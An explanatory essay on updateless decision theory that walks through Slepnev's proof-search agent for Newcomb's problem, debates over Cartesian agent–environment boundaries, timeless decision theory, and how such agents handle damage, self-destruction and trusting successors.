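Knowing its own code does not tell a program what it will do. If the first step of a program is to run itself and wait for the result, the copy also has to run itself first, and none of the copies ever finishes. An agent that simulated its whole world would get stuck in the same way as soon as the simulation reached the agent. (It is also possible to do without quining. *Identity and quining in UDT* considers a "precursor" program that chooses the code of a successor and so doesn't need its own, but the post judges the simplest form of this idea unsatisfactory.)

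### Newcomb's problem as a program

A program can prove things about code without running it. Vladimir Slepnev (2010) uses this in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* to build an agent simple enough to write out. He credits the ideas behind it to Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky.

In Slepnev's construction, the world and the agent are both functions that take no arguments. `agent()` returns a whole number that stands for an action. `world()` contains `agent()` and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both functions but is not told which part of the world's code is itself. The programmer must write a single `agent()` that gets the highest possible utility from many different worlds, without knowing those worlds in advance.

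His example is Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about a reliable predictor and two boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The large box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the large box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in them, but agents who take only the large box end up richer. With 1 for "take only the large box" and 2 for "take both", the problem becomes:

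```
def world():
    small = 1000
    large = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return large + (small if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to `agent()` is the prediction and the second is the choice. The agent itself is a search through proofs:

```
def agent():
    best_action, best_utility = 2, -infinity
    for each proof of up to N symbols:
        if it proves "agent() == a implies world() == u" and u > best_utility:
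            best_action, best_utility = a, u
    return best_action
```

The starting value of 2 is an arbitrary default, in case the search finds nothing. In Newcomb's problem, the search goes as follows:

1. Suppose that `agent() == 2`. The large box is then empty, and the last line of the world adds 0 and 1,000. This proves "`agent() == 2` implies `world() == 1000`".
2. Suppose that `agent() == 1`. The large box then holds 1,000,000, and the last line adds nothing to it. This proves "`agent() == 1` implies `world() == 1000000`".
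3. The search ends. The highest utility it has found is 1,000,000, which goes with action 1, so `agent()` returns 1.
4. Both calls inside `world()` therefore have the value 1, and `world()` returns 1,000,000.

The first two steps rely only on the world's code and on the fact that both calls have the same value. The agent doesn't need to look at its own code, though it will need to in a harder version of the problem.

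The search always ends, because the number of proofs of up to N symbols is finite and `agent()` never calls itself. But it may take extremely long. In a language of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols to check, and useful proofs are often longer than that. Slepnev agreed that his algorithm was completely impractical. He wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still consider alternatives.

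Unlike Dai's S, this agent receives no input. It can still handle observations if the number it returns stands for a whole policy, as in UDT1.1, and `world()` looks up what that policy prescribes in each situation. A coin toss can be represented as an average over its outcomes. In counterfactual mugging, `world()` would average the balances after heads and tails, and the agent would prove that paying yields more than refusing.

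### Reasoning from a false supposition

The agent returns 1, so the supposition in the first step was false. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so "`agent() == 2` implies `world() == 5000000`" is also true. If the agent proved that, it would take both boxes and get $1,000.

Slepnev argues that the agent can't prove that the world returns 5,000,000 if the agent returns 2, because the agent would act on that proof and return 2. The world would then return 1,000, contradicting the proof, and this can't happen if the proof system is consistent.

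A reader of Slepnev's post extended the argument to false statements about low utilities. If the agent could prove two different utilities for one action, it could also prove that the action leads to a contradiction and, since anything follows from a contradiction, that the action yields ten million. It would then take the action it had just shown to be impossible. So if the proof system is consistent and N allows the extra steps, the agent can prove only one utility for each action. In Newcomb's problem, these are the utilities it found in the first two steps. The conditions matter because other versions of the agent can be misled by a spurious proof, which shows that an action leads to a bad result but is valid only because the agent never takes that action.

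The agent can't go through this argument itself. To conclude in advance that it will return 1, it would have to prove that its search won't find a proof that returning 2 yields some enormous utility, which requires proving that its proof system is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So the agent can't discover which of its suppositions is false while it is still searching. Slepnev offers this as an account of "could". The agent could take both boxes in the sense that it can reason from that supposition without reaching a contradiction.

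Whether a program can prove its own output depends on its rule for acting. *AI cooperation in practice*, which Slepnev wrote under his forum name, cousin_it, describes a program that looks for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and if every search fails it returns 0. Slepnev concluded that it returns 1. The code guarantees that if a short enough proof of "this program returns 1" exists, the program returns 1. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. Using a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, it follows that the program finds the proof and returns 1. The utility-maximising agent has no such guarantee, because it will abandon any action if it finds a better one.

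Another reader of Slepnev's post found that an agent can choose badly if it uses probabilities instead of proofs, as Dai's mathematical intuition module does, even when the module rarely gives a high probability to a false statement. Suppose a world returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and a module designed to mislead the agent gives 99% to both "action 1 implies a utility of 1" and "action 2 implies a utility of 5". The agent chooses action 2 and gets 995 less than it could have. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1. The proof search avoids this error because it needs a proof, and no short proof leads from that world's code to a utility of 1.

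Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, takes up the more basic question of how an agent can control what a constant program returns. Such a program takes no arguments, so its code already fixes the number it returns. Nesov answers that the agent doesn't know the number and usually can't calculate it. The agent also can't infer whether a statement about its own decision, such as "`agent() == 1`", is true, but it can make the statement true. Doing so settles everything that follows from the statement, including what the world program returns. He calls a pair of implications like the two in Newcomb's problem a moral argument for the better action.

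### A world that never mentions the agent

One reader wondered why the agent needs proofs, since it could replace every `agent()` in the world's code with 1, run the result, do the same with 2, and choose the action with the better outcome. On the version of Newcomb's problem above, this gives the same answer with far less work, and Slepnev admitted that his algorithm adds little in such cases. The algorithm is useful when the world contains a program that provably returns the same value as `agent()` but is written differently.

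Nesov's example replaces the first call, the prediction, with a different program that always gives the same output as the agent and otherwise need not resemble it. He noted that one can replace the second call too:

```
def world():
    small = 1000
    large = 0 if predictor() == 2 else 1000000
    return large + (small if chooser() == 2 else 0)
```

The world's code no longer contains `agent()` at all, so an agent that looks for its own name finds nothing to replace. Suppose that `predictor()` is a translation of the agent into another programming language, and that `chooser()` goes through the same proofs in the same order but in batches of a thousand. The agent now needs its own source code, so that it can compare it with theirs:

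1. It proves that `predictor() == agent()`, by showing that each step of the translation has the same effect as a step of the original.
2. It proves that `chooser() == agent()`, because working in batches changes neither the list of proofs nor the one that comes out best.
3. It supposes that `agent() == 2`. Both other programs then return 2, so the large box is empty and `world()` returns 1,000.
4. It supposes that `agent() == 1`. Both other programs then return 1, and `world()` returns 1,000,000.
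5. It returns 1.

In each of the first two steps, the agent proves that two programs return the same value without learning what that value is. If it proved only the second equality, it would recognise itself in `chooser()` but treat the prediction as independent of its decision. Taking both boxes would then seem to be worth 1,000 more, whatever the large box held. The agent would therefore return 2, `predictor()` would also return 2, and the large box would be empty.

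*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) defines causal decision theory (CDT) by this mistake. The post divides an agent's reasoning between a simulator, which runs pieces of the world's code for a limited time, and a correlator, which looks for proofs that two pieces of code return the same value. A CDT agent, by this definition, has only the simulator. It can never finish simulating a copy of itself, so it treats the copy's output as unknown and unrelated to its own, and takes both boxes. In the comments, the post's author agreed that even this agent takes only the large box if the world calls the same function twice, as Slepnev's does. CDT and UDT choose differently only when the second copy has a different name.

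The correlator has to be a real theorem prover. The author had hoped running code and comparing texts would be enough, but a commenter gave the example of two functions, `f()` and `g()`, that are too long to run. To show that `f() + g()` equals `g() + f()`, the agent has to use the fact that the order of addition doesn't matter. Since the search stops at N symbols, the agent recognises only copies whose equivalence has a short enough proof. Programs that merely tend to agree with the agent, or share only part of its code, need further treatment.

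The method works less well when the world contains agents with different aims. Slepnev warned that an agent that reasons about another agent in this way will "fail miserably". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Slepnev thought that even slightly unequal payoffs would defeat two proof-searching agents. Each would have to prove what the other will do, which requires proving that the other's search won't find anything better.

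### Finding oneself by proof

Bensinger wanted an agent that weighs bridge hypotheses linking its experience to the world, but Slepnev's and Nesov's agents don't use them. Nesov writes of his agent that "a priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere". It has to discover which parts of the world depend on its decision, and there may be several or none. He calls this ambient control, because the agent acts from wherever its decision has consequences rather than from a given location.

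The link between the agent and a part of its world is then a statement such as `predictor() == agent()`, which follows from the code of the two programs. The agent only has to find a proof of this statement, whereas it would have to give a bridge hypothesis a prior probability and compare its simplicity with that of rival hypotheses.

Dai has defended the same view with an example from number theory. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Anyone who knows this can predict that a computer searching for a counterexample will never find one, whether it is made of silicon or brass. A fact of pure mathematics therefore has consequences for physical objects. What a decision algorithm returns on a given input is also a mathematical fact, so it has consequences for any physical object that runs the algorithm. An agent may be unsure whether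 an object runs the algorithm, just as someone may be unsure whether a computer is searching for counterexamples to Fermat. Dai concludes that the agent needs no special rules about agents and their experiences.

This reduces one problem to another but leaves the second unsolved. Slepnev gives his agent the correct source code of its world, whereas an agent in a physical world would have to guess the code and then decide which pieces of matter carry out which calculations. Dai answers that any machine able to use mathematics to predict physical systems has to do this, whatever its decision theory. If he is right, the agent's own place in the world is no harder to find than anything else's.

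### A world that takes the agent as an argument

It is easy to write the same problem in a way that loses this advantage. In another of Nesov's versions, the world has a parameter for the agent's action:

```
def world(action):
    small = 1000
    large = 0 if predictor() == 2 else 1000000
    return large + (small if action == 2 else 0)
```

The action now enters from outside, as AIXI's actions do. The parameter seems to mark the one place where the agent makes a difference. An agent that assumes this will try 1 and 2 as values of the parameter, leave `predictor()` unchanged, and take both boxes. Nesov calls this explicit dependence bias. He suggests defining a new function with no arguments that returns `world(agent())`. The agent should then forget where the parameter was and work out all the dependencies from scratch. The code is almost the same as before, but the agent no longer assumes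 that the parameter is its only connection to the world.

One could also pass the agent's whole program to the world, as `world(agent)`. The world can then run the program twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice, so an agent that compares the results for different programs gets Newcomb's problem right. But the world's own code leaves out the agent, and the designer has decided in advance where to insert it. If that code already includes another copy of the agent, such as `predictor()`, the agent will mistake it for part of the environment unless it also searches the world's code for copies of itself. This design still has a Cartesian boundary, although a whole program crosses it instead of a single action.

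One reason to prefer a world with a parameter is that it matches the way people usually state decision problems, with the question kept separate from the method of answering it. This form also excludes peculiar worlds, such as one that pays a dollar if the agent's source code, read as a number, is prime. And if the designer has correctly marked every place where the agent's decision matters, the agent loses nothing by relying on the marks. But somebody has to find those places first, a task that Slepnev's agent does for itself.

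A world that contains the agent's code can also describe situations that a world receiving only the agent's action cannot. For example, it could count the steps that `agent()` takes, and so include Soares's box of prizes, where too much calculation overheats the hardware. But the proof search doesn't handle such a world well, because it takes the same number of steps whatever it finds and so cannot reduce its calculation. Slepnev claimed success only for worlds that depend only on the value `agent()` returns. If the world inspects the agent's source code or measures its running time, he wrote, "all bets are off", since for any agent one can write a world that singles it out for punishment.

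The difference between the two designs caused a misunderstanding in 2013, when Yudkowsky called UDT itself Cartesian because he remembered a version in which the universe took the agent as an argument.

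## Does the theory remove the boundary between agent and environment?

In that June 2013 exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that UDT, as then formulated, divided the universe into an environment and a UDT algorithm in a "Cartesian bubble". His own timeless decision theory (TDT) was supposed to do better. He expected the final theory to look more like TDT, modified to handle UDT's problems, than like UDT modified to be naturalistic.

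Dai replied that he had designed UDT to get away from the dualism of AIXI, and asked where the bubble was. When Yudkowsky described the version of UDT he remembered, Slepnev answered that for several years people had been discussing a universe program that takes no arguments. Dai said none of his versions were like the one Yudkowsky described.

Yudkowsky then made a better objection, quoting Dai's 2009 description of the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine. He thought a large computation containing separate copies of S differed from a world in which some things are correlated with the agent without being exact copies of it. Dai answered that the sentence only explained how to treat physical consequences as logical ones. The same post also covered programs that match S only in part. Dai granted that he hadn't written explicitly about looser correlations, but he expected the mathematical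 intuition module to handle them at least as well as TDT would.

Another participant argued that there's "nothing Cartesian about UDT" by describing a universe whose program has no subroutine for the agent. The example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell lives or dies at every step depending on its current state and how many of its neighbours are alive. Suppose such a universe starts from a simple pattern, runs for a very long time, and by natural selection produces a structure logically equivalent to the agent's source code. The universe's program contains only the rules and the starting pattern, but what the structure does still depends logically on what the agent's code returns, which is enough for proof-based UDT. Dai's version works with probabilities and wouldn't need exact equivalence.

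Yudkowsky also complained that UDT agents are open to blackmail. He thought such an agent takes the blackmailer's strategy as fixed, and doesn't realise that the blackmailer threatens it only after simulating it and finding that it would pay. Someone else doubted this, because an agent that knows the blackmailer's payoffs can work out that a policy of refusing brings no threats. The doubter is right if, in the world-program, the blackmailer runs the simulation first and threatens only agents that would pay, because the threat then depends on the agent's policy, just as Omega's prize does in counterfactual mugging.

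### What timeless decision theory does differently

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, starts from causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Imagine two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows each one's exact starting state but hasn't done the multiplication is unsure what they will display. By the usual rules for causal graphs, this person already knows all the causes, so learning one result should reveal nothing about the other. But anyone who hears that the Mars calculator shows 56,088 will conclude that the one on Venus shows it too.

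Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication itself, with an arrow to each display. The node stands for logical uncertainty and behaves like an ordinary cause. If the transistors are slightly unreliable and a third calculator shows 56,086, all three displays would count as noisy evidence about the same node.

A TDT agent gives its own decision a node of this kind, with arrows to its body, to any copies and to any predictor that simulates it. It then chooses by

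$$\arg\max_{A}\sum_{O}U(O)\,P(\text{this computation yields }A\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow O\mid\text{rest of universe}),$$

where $A$ is an action, $O$ is an outcome, and the box and arrow mean "if it were so, then". To evaluate an action, the agent performs what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls surgery on the graph. It sets the node to that action, ignores whatever would normally determine it, and works out what changes downstream.

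Causal decision theory performs surgery on the physical act, which cuts the act off from the rest of the universe. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and still assigns the ordinary base-rate probability to the million being there, because the surgery makes the box's contents independent of the choice. An agent using timeless decision theory (TDT) first takes into account the starting state of its own computation, including whatever shaped the agent, such as a human's upbringing and education. Only the output of the computation is then left to vary.

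TDT's graph has one advantage over Dai's formula in that it explicitly represents the noise between a calculation and the machine that carries it out, whereas UDT leaves this to the mathematical intuition module. But someone has to construct the graph before TDT can use it. Yudkowsky's own list of gaps includes computations that are uncertainly correlated and computations that reason about one another without exact simulation, which are much the same cases he later challenged Dai on. TDT also takes as given its set of actions and which computation is "this" one, so it is hardly less Cartesian than UDT, though it is more explicit about how the agent connects to the world.

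### Does UDT need bridging rules?

The argument resumed in early 2014, when Bensinger was publishing his posts on AIXI. Dai asked him whether he was writing at length about a solved problem. Dai based the question on his argument, illustrated with Fermat's Last Theorem, that an agent able to trace the physical consequences of logical facts needs no special bridging rules.

Bensinger replied that this would be extremely good news. He and several others didn't understand UDT well enough to tell whether it solved the problem or only restated it. He asked for concrete examples of UDT agents behaving better than AIXI. Another participant explained that a UDT agent could do without bridging rules by searching, as proof-based UDT does, for proofs that connect its own input-output map to the result of each universe model.

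Yudkowsky's reply was more favourable than his remarks of the previous year. He granted that UDT plausibly answers part of the problem of naturalized induction, particularly part of how to write bridging laws, and called this exciting. For example, suppose a robot's camera stores dark as 0 and light as 1, and the agent also considers a world in which the hardware stores them the other way round and the software allows for it. The choice to stop in the dark ought to carry over from one robot to the other, because they differ only in labelling. A good mathematical intuition module would infer this, so nobody would have to supply a separate rule for each labelling. Yudkowsky agreed in principle, but pointed out that nobody had such a module.

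He then listed what UDT leaves out:

- which universes the agent should consider, and with what prior;
- how it finds the processes in a universe that carry out its own computation;
- how it reasons with a model smaller than the world, without simulating every atom;
- how it modifies itself, given that it consists of parts;
- how it updates if nobody has settled in advance what counts as its senses.

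Dai agreed that the prior was an unsolved problem. He thought that reasoning at several levels of detail and reasoning about oneself might both follow from a good theory of logical uncertainty. He considered a problem solved if it could be reduced to another that people must solve anyway. Yudkowsky didn't use "solved" that way. He compared Dai's hope to expecting to derive the one true prior from probability theory, and thought that even a good theory of logical uncertainty would leave a lot to fill in. Bensinger added that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or helps people understand the original, since one could merge every problem about an AI into the problem of choosing its policy.

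By Bensinger's test, Dai's reduction counts as progress. It replaces a special question about minds and matter with a general one about how mathematics applies to physical things, which people can study without mentioning agents. It does less for the last item on Yudkowsky's list. Dai said he didn't understand why unsettled senses were a problem for UDT, and the older picture of the agent remains most intact on this point.

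### Four kinds of boundary

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "Cartesian", which can mean at least four things:

- The agent is a different kind of thing from its environment.
- The agent has no location in the world.
- The agent deals with the world only through fixed input and output channels.
- Nothing in the world can interfere with the agent's computation.

AIXI is Cartesian in all four ways. A theory might remove some of these boundaries and keep others, so it makes sense to check separately whether UDT removes each one.

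UDT does best at allowing the agent to be part of the environment it considers. AIXI can't be part of any environment it considers, but Slepnev's agent is a finite program, and so is a world that runs it twice. Dai's S is also a program in both UDT1.0 and UDT1.1, although nobody can yet write the part that supplies its mathematical intuition. Scoring every policy one at a time would take far more computing power than our universe seems to offer, but this is only a problem of size, since a large enough universe could still contain the machine.

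On location, a Cartesian mind is nowhere, and stays there. A UDT agent doesn't begin with a location either, but it can discover that its decision makes a difference in one place or in several. In proof-based UDT, it doesn't even have to decide which pattern of cells in a Game of Life universe is "me". It needs a proof that runs from its output to the world's utility, and recognising a copy of itself is only a useful step in such a proof. UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 leave the same work to the mathematical intuition module. So all three versions allow the agent a place in the world, provided that it can do the reasoning needed to find it. (How an agent could pick out its own computation in real physics is a harder matter.)

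### Who decides what counts as input?

An older LessWrong wiki page justifies UDT by the need to treat the agent as part of its world. It criticises causal decision theory for making the agent's choice an uncaused cause, as in dualist theories of free will. It then defines the optimal agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions. That definition applies only if someone has already sorted the world's events into observations, actions and everything else.

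*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* assumes a Cartesian boundary from the start and uses four types of variable: actions, observations, environmental states and internal states. UDT1.1 treats environmental states and the agent's internal states alike, as stages in the run of a world-program, and the utility function can depend on either. But the agent can still choose only among policies that take observations as inputs and return actions as outputs.

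Dai's practical defence was that a UDT agent would have a pre-processor that turns sense data into some arbitrary digital format. The agent would compute the best map from inputs to outputs, apply it to the input it receives, and send the result to its actuators. He asked whether this counted as a predetermined boundary, and why anyone would need to handle cases that lacked one.

The defence is stronger than it looks, because a UDT agent's channels are part of the world it models. AIXI's formula guarantees one input per cycle, whereas UDT's world-program computes what happens to the camera, the wire and the machine at the end of the wire. It may call the agent's program, S, with the same input in three places, or never call it at all. If somebody crosses the wires to the robot's arms, the world-program computes that too. The agent also doesn't have to assume that an input is accurate, since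 it uses the input only to look up what to do.

The agent does not have to be told what its inputs mean. If an evolved structure in the Game of Life computes S, some arrangement of cells serves as the input string, and the agent can in principle work out which one by studying the structure. But UDT does fix in advance that S receives a string and returns a string, so a policy is a table with one row for every string that S might receive.

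Yudkowsky objected by asking what happens when the agent gets a new sensor. A robot with two possible actions and a camera that reports only light or dark has two possible inputs and therefore four policies. If its owner adds a thermometer that reports only hot or cold, the robot has four possible inputs and 16 policies. None of the original four policies specifies an action for "dark and hot". The robot could ignore the thermometer, or somebody could decide which old input each new reading corresponds to, but UDT1.1 has no rule for deciding this.

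A defender of Dai could answer that the table should have had more rows from the start. His original X was a string of bits. If S accepts strings of any length, the row for "dark and hot" exists before the thermometer does, and the agent learns the row's purpose from world-programs in which somebody fits a thermometer. This works as long as the new device sends its readings to the old input port and the agent's prior already includes worlds where that happens. The policy must then cover every device anyone might attach.

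It doesn't work for events that never reach the port. Yudkowsky thought a naturalistic agent should be able to treat arbitrary events in its own memory chips as observations. For example, if the robot's processor makes more mistakes when it is hot, those mistakes are evidence about the temperature. Dai's X includes the agent's memories, so a mistake that leaves a trace in memory can influence the next decision. But something still has to determine which parts of the machine's state go into X and which belong to S.

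That division can decide whether the agent wins or loses. In Dai's game with the numbered copies, UDT1.1 wins $20 because the number is part of the input, so a single policy covers both copies. If the number is written into each copy's code instead, the copies are two different programs with no input, and each can choose only its own output. If each program thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B, its own options tie, the alphabetical rule picks A both times, and they get nothing. The two machines could be physically the same as before, including the digit in memory that distinguishes them, so the $20 depends on whether the designer counted that digit as input or as code. A clever enough agent might notice that the two programs share a template and treat the digit as the template's input, but UDT1.1 has no rule for when to do so.

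In proof-based UDT, `agent()` takes no arguments, but when the number it returns stands for a policy, some device in the world has to look up each action in a table, and the device's design still contains a list of inputs. This is an improvement in that the device is part of the world's code, so the agent can prove things about it, including that it sometimes misreads the table. The agent doesn't have to be told which number stands for which policy, since it only needs to prove how much utility each number leads to. But if the device looks up actions by camera reading alone, no number will make the robot respond to the thermometer.

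Yudkowsky mentioned a possible solution, letting the agent build a successor. The agent could output a full design for a new agent with new senses, so even a narrow output channel would be enough to replace the whole interface. This turns the problem of new sensors into the tiling problem, which is how an agent can trust the agents it builds, and how they can trust theirs. By Löb's theorem, a consistent agent can't prove in general that whatever its own proof system proves is true, so it can't fully vouch for a successor that acts on proofs in the same system. Yudkowsky thought building a successor might work if it brought no further problems into UDT, which he called a big assumption.

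### Choosing a program for a machine

In the 2014 discussion, Yudkowsky said that the version of UDT he wrote down maximises over maps from sensory sequences to actions, and asked whether any version maximises over something else. Vanessa Kosoy proposed a version that maximises over the programs that could be installed on a given abstract robot, which consists of a universal Turing machine and some input channels. She said that input channels and arbitrary events in memory have similar status in her formalism.

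The change gives the agent options that a table of inputs and outputs can't express. In Soares's box of prizes, a long calculation may overheat the hardware and destroy everything. One program takes a single prize at once, for a reward of 1. Another calculates the code without a break, overheats the machine and gets 0. A third calculates the code with pauses to let the hardware cool, and gets 10. The second and third may enter the same code, and so have the same outputs, but Kosoy's method can score them differently because it counts the effects of running each program. She said the function she wanted to maximise takes everything into account, including limited computing resources.

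Part of the interface remains, because Kosoy has moved the fixed boundary from the agent's senses to its hardware. Someone has to specify the machine, including its instruction set and input channels, before a program can be scored. If an engineer later installs a processor of a different design, the history of the universe can include that change, and a program that helped cause it can get the credit. But the candidates are still programs for the original machine.

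A designer who is about to install a program normally knows what machine it will run on, and loses little by taking the machine as given. For the same reason, Dai's question about why anyone needs to do without a boundary is a reasonable one to ask about an ordinary robot with a digital input port. It is less reasonable for an agent that evolved, or that has rebuilt itself several times since its designer left, because such an agent has to work out which events it can respond to and which it can bring about. Demski and Garrabrant count the absence of well-defined input and output channels among the features of embedded agents. By that standard, both UDT1.1 and Kosoy's version embed the agent only in part.

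Kosoy's answer is also incomplete, as she acknowledged, because she couldn't write down the best program of a given length. Her function measures how good a program is but doesn't show how the best one would recognise a new sensor or understand its own parts.

### Thinking as a physical event

UDT removes part of the fourth boundary, the one that protects the agent's computation from interference. S is a mathematical object, and nobody can change what it returns on a given input, any more than they can change the product of 123 and 456. But somebody can take a hammer to the machine, after which the machine no longer computes S. A world-program can include the hammer, so all three versions can represent the damage as a loss of influence over what happens next. (Whether the agent will then take sensible precautions is a separate question.)

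The agent's thinking can also affect the world by routes other than its output. In the comments on *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* (2013), Yudkowsky matches decision theories to the problems they handle well. Causal decision theory suits problems in which only the agent's physical act affects the payoff, so nobody else runs a similar algorithm or learns about the agent's algorithm except through that act. TDT suits problems in which the payoff depends on the kind of decision the agent makes in the world it actually encounters. UDT also handles payoffs that depend on what the agent would have done in worlds it might have encountered but didn't.

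All of these are classes of what Yudkowsky calls fair problems, in which the way an agent arrives at a decision does not affect its payoff. An agent that maximises expected utility and one that picks the first option in alphabetical order get the same payoff if they make the same decision. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, but a problem is unfair if its predictor reads the agent's source code and punishes only followers of causal decision theory.

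Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. One commenter imagined an Omega that tests whether an agent behaves like a follower of the supposedly best decision theory. Omega then offers the agent a choice between $1 and a second sum, which is $2 if the agent behaves like a follower and $100 otherwise. Followers of the theory can get at most $2, while other agents can get $100. The same problem can be constructed for any decision theory.

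But fairness also excludes much of ordinary physics, where two agents that reach the same decision by different routes can get different results, as with Soares's box of prizes. AIXI represents every environment as if only the agent's outputs matter, and UDT keeps this assumption in its list of alternatives. The world-program can show that S takes an hour to decide, but UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 compare what would happen if S returned different outputs, and proof-based UDT compares one number with another. None of them considers deciding sooner. If the robot is standing on a railway line, S may correctly conclude after an hour that it should step aside. Kosoy's method would give a higher score to a cruder program that steps aside at once.

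## Can an updateless agent foresee its own destruction or modification?

Bensinger used the anvil to argue that AIXI cannot recognize that crushing its case would end its own choices. In the 2014 discussion, one participant explained why a UDT agent, which cares about worlds instead of rewards, should do better. If it drops an anvil on the robot, far less in that world will depend on what it returns later, so the participant concluded that the agent would avoid this unless its preferences were very strange.

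The conclusion needs a small correction, because UDT scores the history of a world, not the agent's influence over it. Losing influence is bad only if the world then goes worse. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a robot can work in a laboratory for ten days, and each day's work adds 10 to the world's utility. Dropping the anvil yields a measurement worth 15 but crushes the computer:

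```
def world():
    total = 0
    for day in range(1, 11):
        if S(day) == "drop":
            return total + 15
        total = total + 10
    return total
```

Dropping the anvil on the first day earns 15, while working that day earns 10. But once the anvil drops, the world-program never calls S again, so the total stays at 15. Working every day earns 100. The best policy is to work for nine days and drop the anvil on the tenth, which earns 105. The agent places no separate value on survival, so it protects the machine only while the machine has useful work left to do.

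Another participant objected that an agent must both predict the effect of an anvil and have an urge to avoid it, an urge people got from evolution. In UDT, the utility function has to supply the urge. An agent that cared only about the measurement would have no reason to wait until the tenth day.

UDT also has an answer to Bensinger's point that people learn about death by watching others die. Some world-programs apply one set of physical laws to every robot, including the one that runs S. The agent's policy specifies what to do after seeing an identical robot crushed, and that choice matters only in worlds where the agent can see this happen. If the prior favours simple programs, it should give most of the weight among those worlds to ones where an anvil would also crush the agent's own machine.

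An updateless agent can still destroy itself if it is wrong about anvils. Suppose the measurement is useful only on the first day, and the computer survives in some worlds. In those worlds, the robot can take the measurement and then work for nine days, for a total of 105. In the others, dropping the anvil still yields 15. Working throughout yields 100 in either case, so the agent drops the anvil if it gives the worlds where the computer is destroyed less than 1/18 of the total weight. Bensinger's critics were right that irreversible mistakes endanger any agent that has to learn. UDT removes only the additional problem that AIXI cannot represent its own computation as part of the world.

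### When the machine no longer runs the program

Damage short of destruction is harder to handle. The easiest case is a faulty chip between the computer and the robot's wheels. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that going right is worth 100 and going left is worth nothing, and that the chip sometimes reverses the command:

| Chance of reversal | Expected utility if S returns "right" | Expected utility if S returns "left" |
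|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 20 | 80 |

The chip is part of the world-program, so the agent needs no special rule for it. The agent returns "right" in the first case and "left" in the last. If it could first repair the chip, reducing its payoff by 20, it would do so whenever the chance of reversal was between 20% and 80%. AIXI can learn to compensate for such a chip too.

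If the fault is in the processor, the machine may run some other program, D, instead of S. S can predict D's behaviour as it would predict any other part of the world. Suppose a storm is coming. Switching the robot off until the storm passes has a utility of 60. Leaving it on has a utility of 100 if the processor survives, but there is a 10% chance that lightning damages the processor and the robot wrecks the laboratory, for a utility of −500. Leaving the robot on therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so S switches it off. AIXI could represent the damage only as an environment in which its commands have no effect.

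After the lightning strikes, the robot is running D, which may not maximise anything, so UDT can do nothing more. The participant who defended UDT on the anvil problem conceded that the hard part is building a machine whose behaviour depends closely enough on the mathematical object S.

UDT also has an odd blind spot about damage that may already have happened. Suppose a diagnostic test warns S of a 30% chance that its processor is faulty. A correct answer to the current problem is worth 100 and a wrong one nothing, and a sound processor always gets it right. For a cost of 5, S can ask a second computer to check the answer. Whether it should do so depends on what the fault does:

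- If a faulty processor fails only at long calculations, it will still respond to the warning as S would. Asking for a check is then worth 95 in every case, against an average of 70 without one, so S asks.
- If a faulty processor has no logical connection to S, nothing S returns can affect what that machine does. Asking for a check would only lower the payoff from 100 to 95 in the worlds where the processor is sound, so S doesn't ask.

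S is right by its own standard in both cases, but an engineer who wanted a reliable robot would install the check before any fault occurred. So would S, if it had the chance early enough. (Kosoy's later theory gives the agent an ideal copy that nothing in the world can damage.)

### Thinking takes time and energy

Even a processor that works correctly uses time and electricity. As with the robot on the railway line, UDT can't weigh the use of these resources against the benefits of a decision. Suppose S needs three hours to compare two routes, one worth 100 and the other 40, and each hour of calculation reduces the value of either route by 12. After three hours, S correctly chooses the route now worth 64 over the one now worth 4. Tossing a coin at the start would have been worth 70 on average, but S never considers that option.

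The agent can still reduce its future thinking. It might conclude that the robot should toss a coin in all later cases of this kind, saving 6 each time. But reaching that conclusion also takes time, and someone has to decide how long S may spend on it. Unequal computing power can also mean that one copy's choice no longer settles another's, because two machines that run the same search for different lengths of time may return different answers.

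A UDT agent may therefore have good reason to replace itself with a program that uses less computation or runs faster. The participant who discussed the anvil expected this, because a faster version would let the agent's later outputs affect more of the world. The agent then has to decide whether it can trust the replacement.

### Why a prover distrusts its successor

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant treat an agent's future self as just another part of its environment. A successor is worth building only if it can do something the agent can't, which usually means the agent can't predict everything the successor will do.

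Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this tiling problem in 2013 for agents that reason by proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action will achieve its goal. It considers building a cleverer successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms:

1. The agent doesn't know which actions the successor will take.
2. It does know, from the successor's code, that the successor will prove from T that each action achieves the goal.
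3. To conclude that those actions really will achieve the goal, the agent needs to know that what T proves about them is true.
4. Löb's theorem rules this out if T is consistent, so the agent has no proof that the successor is safe, and doesn't build it.

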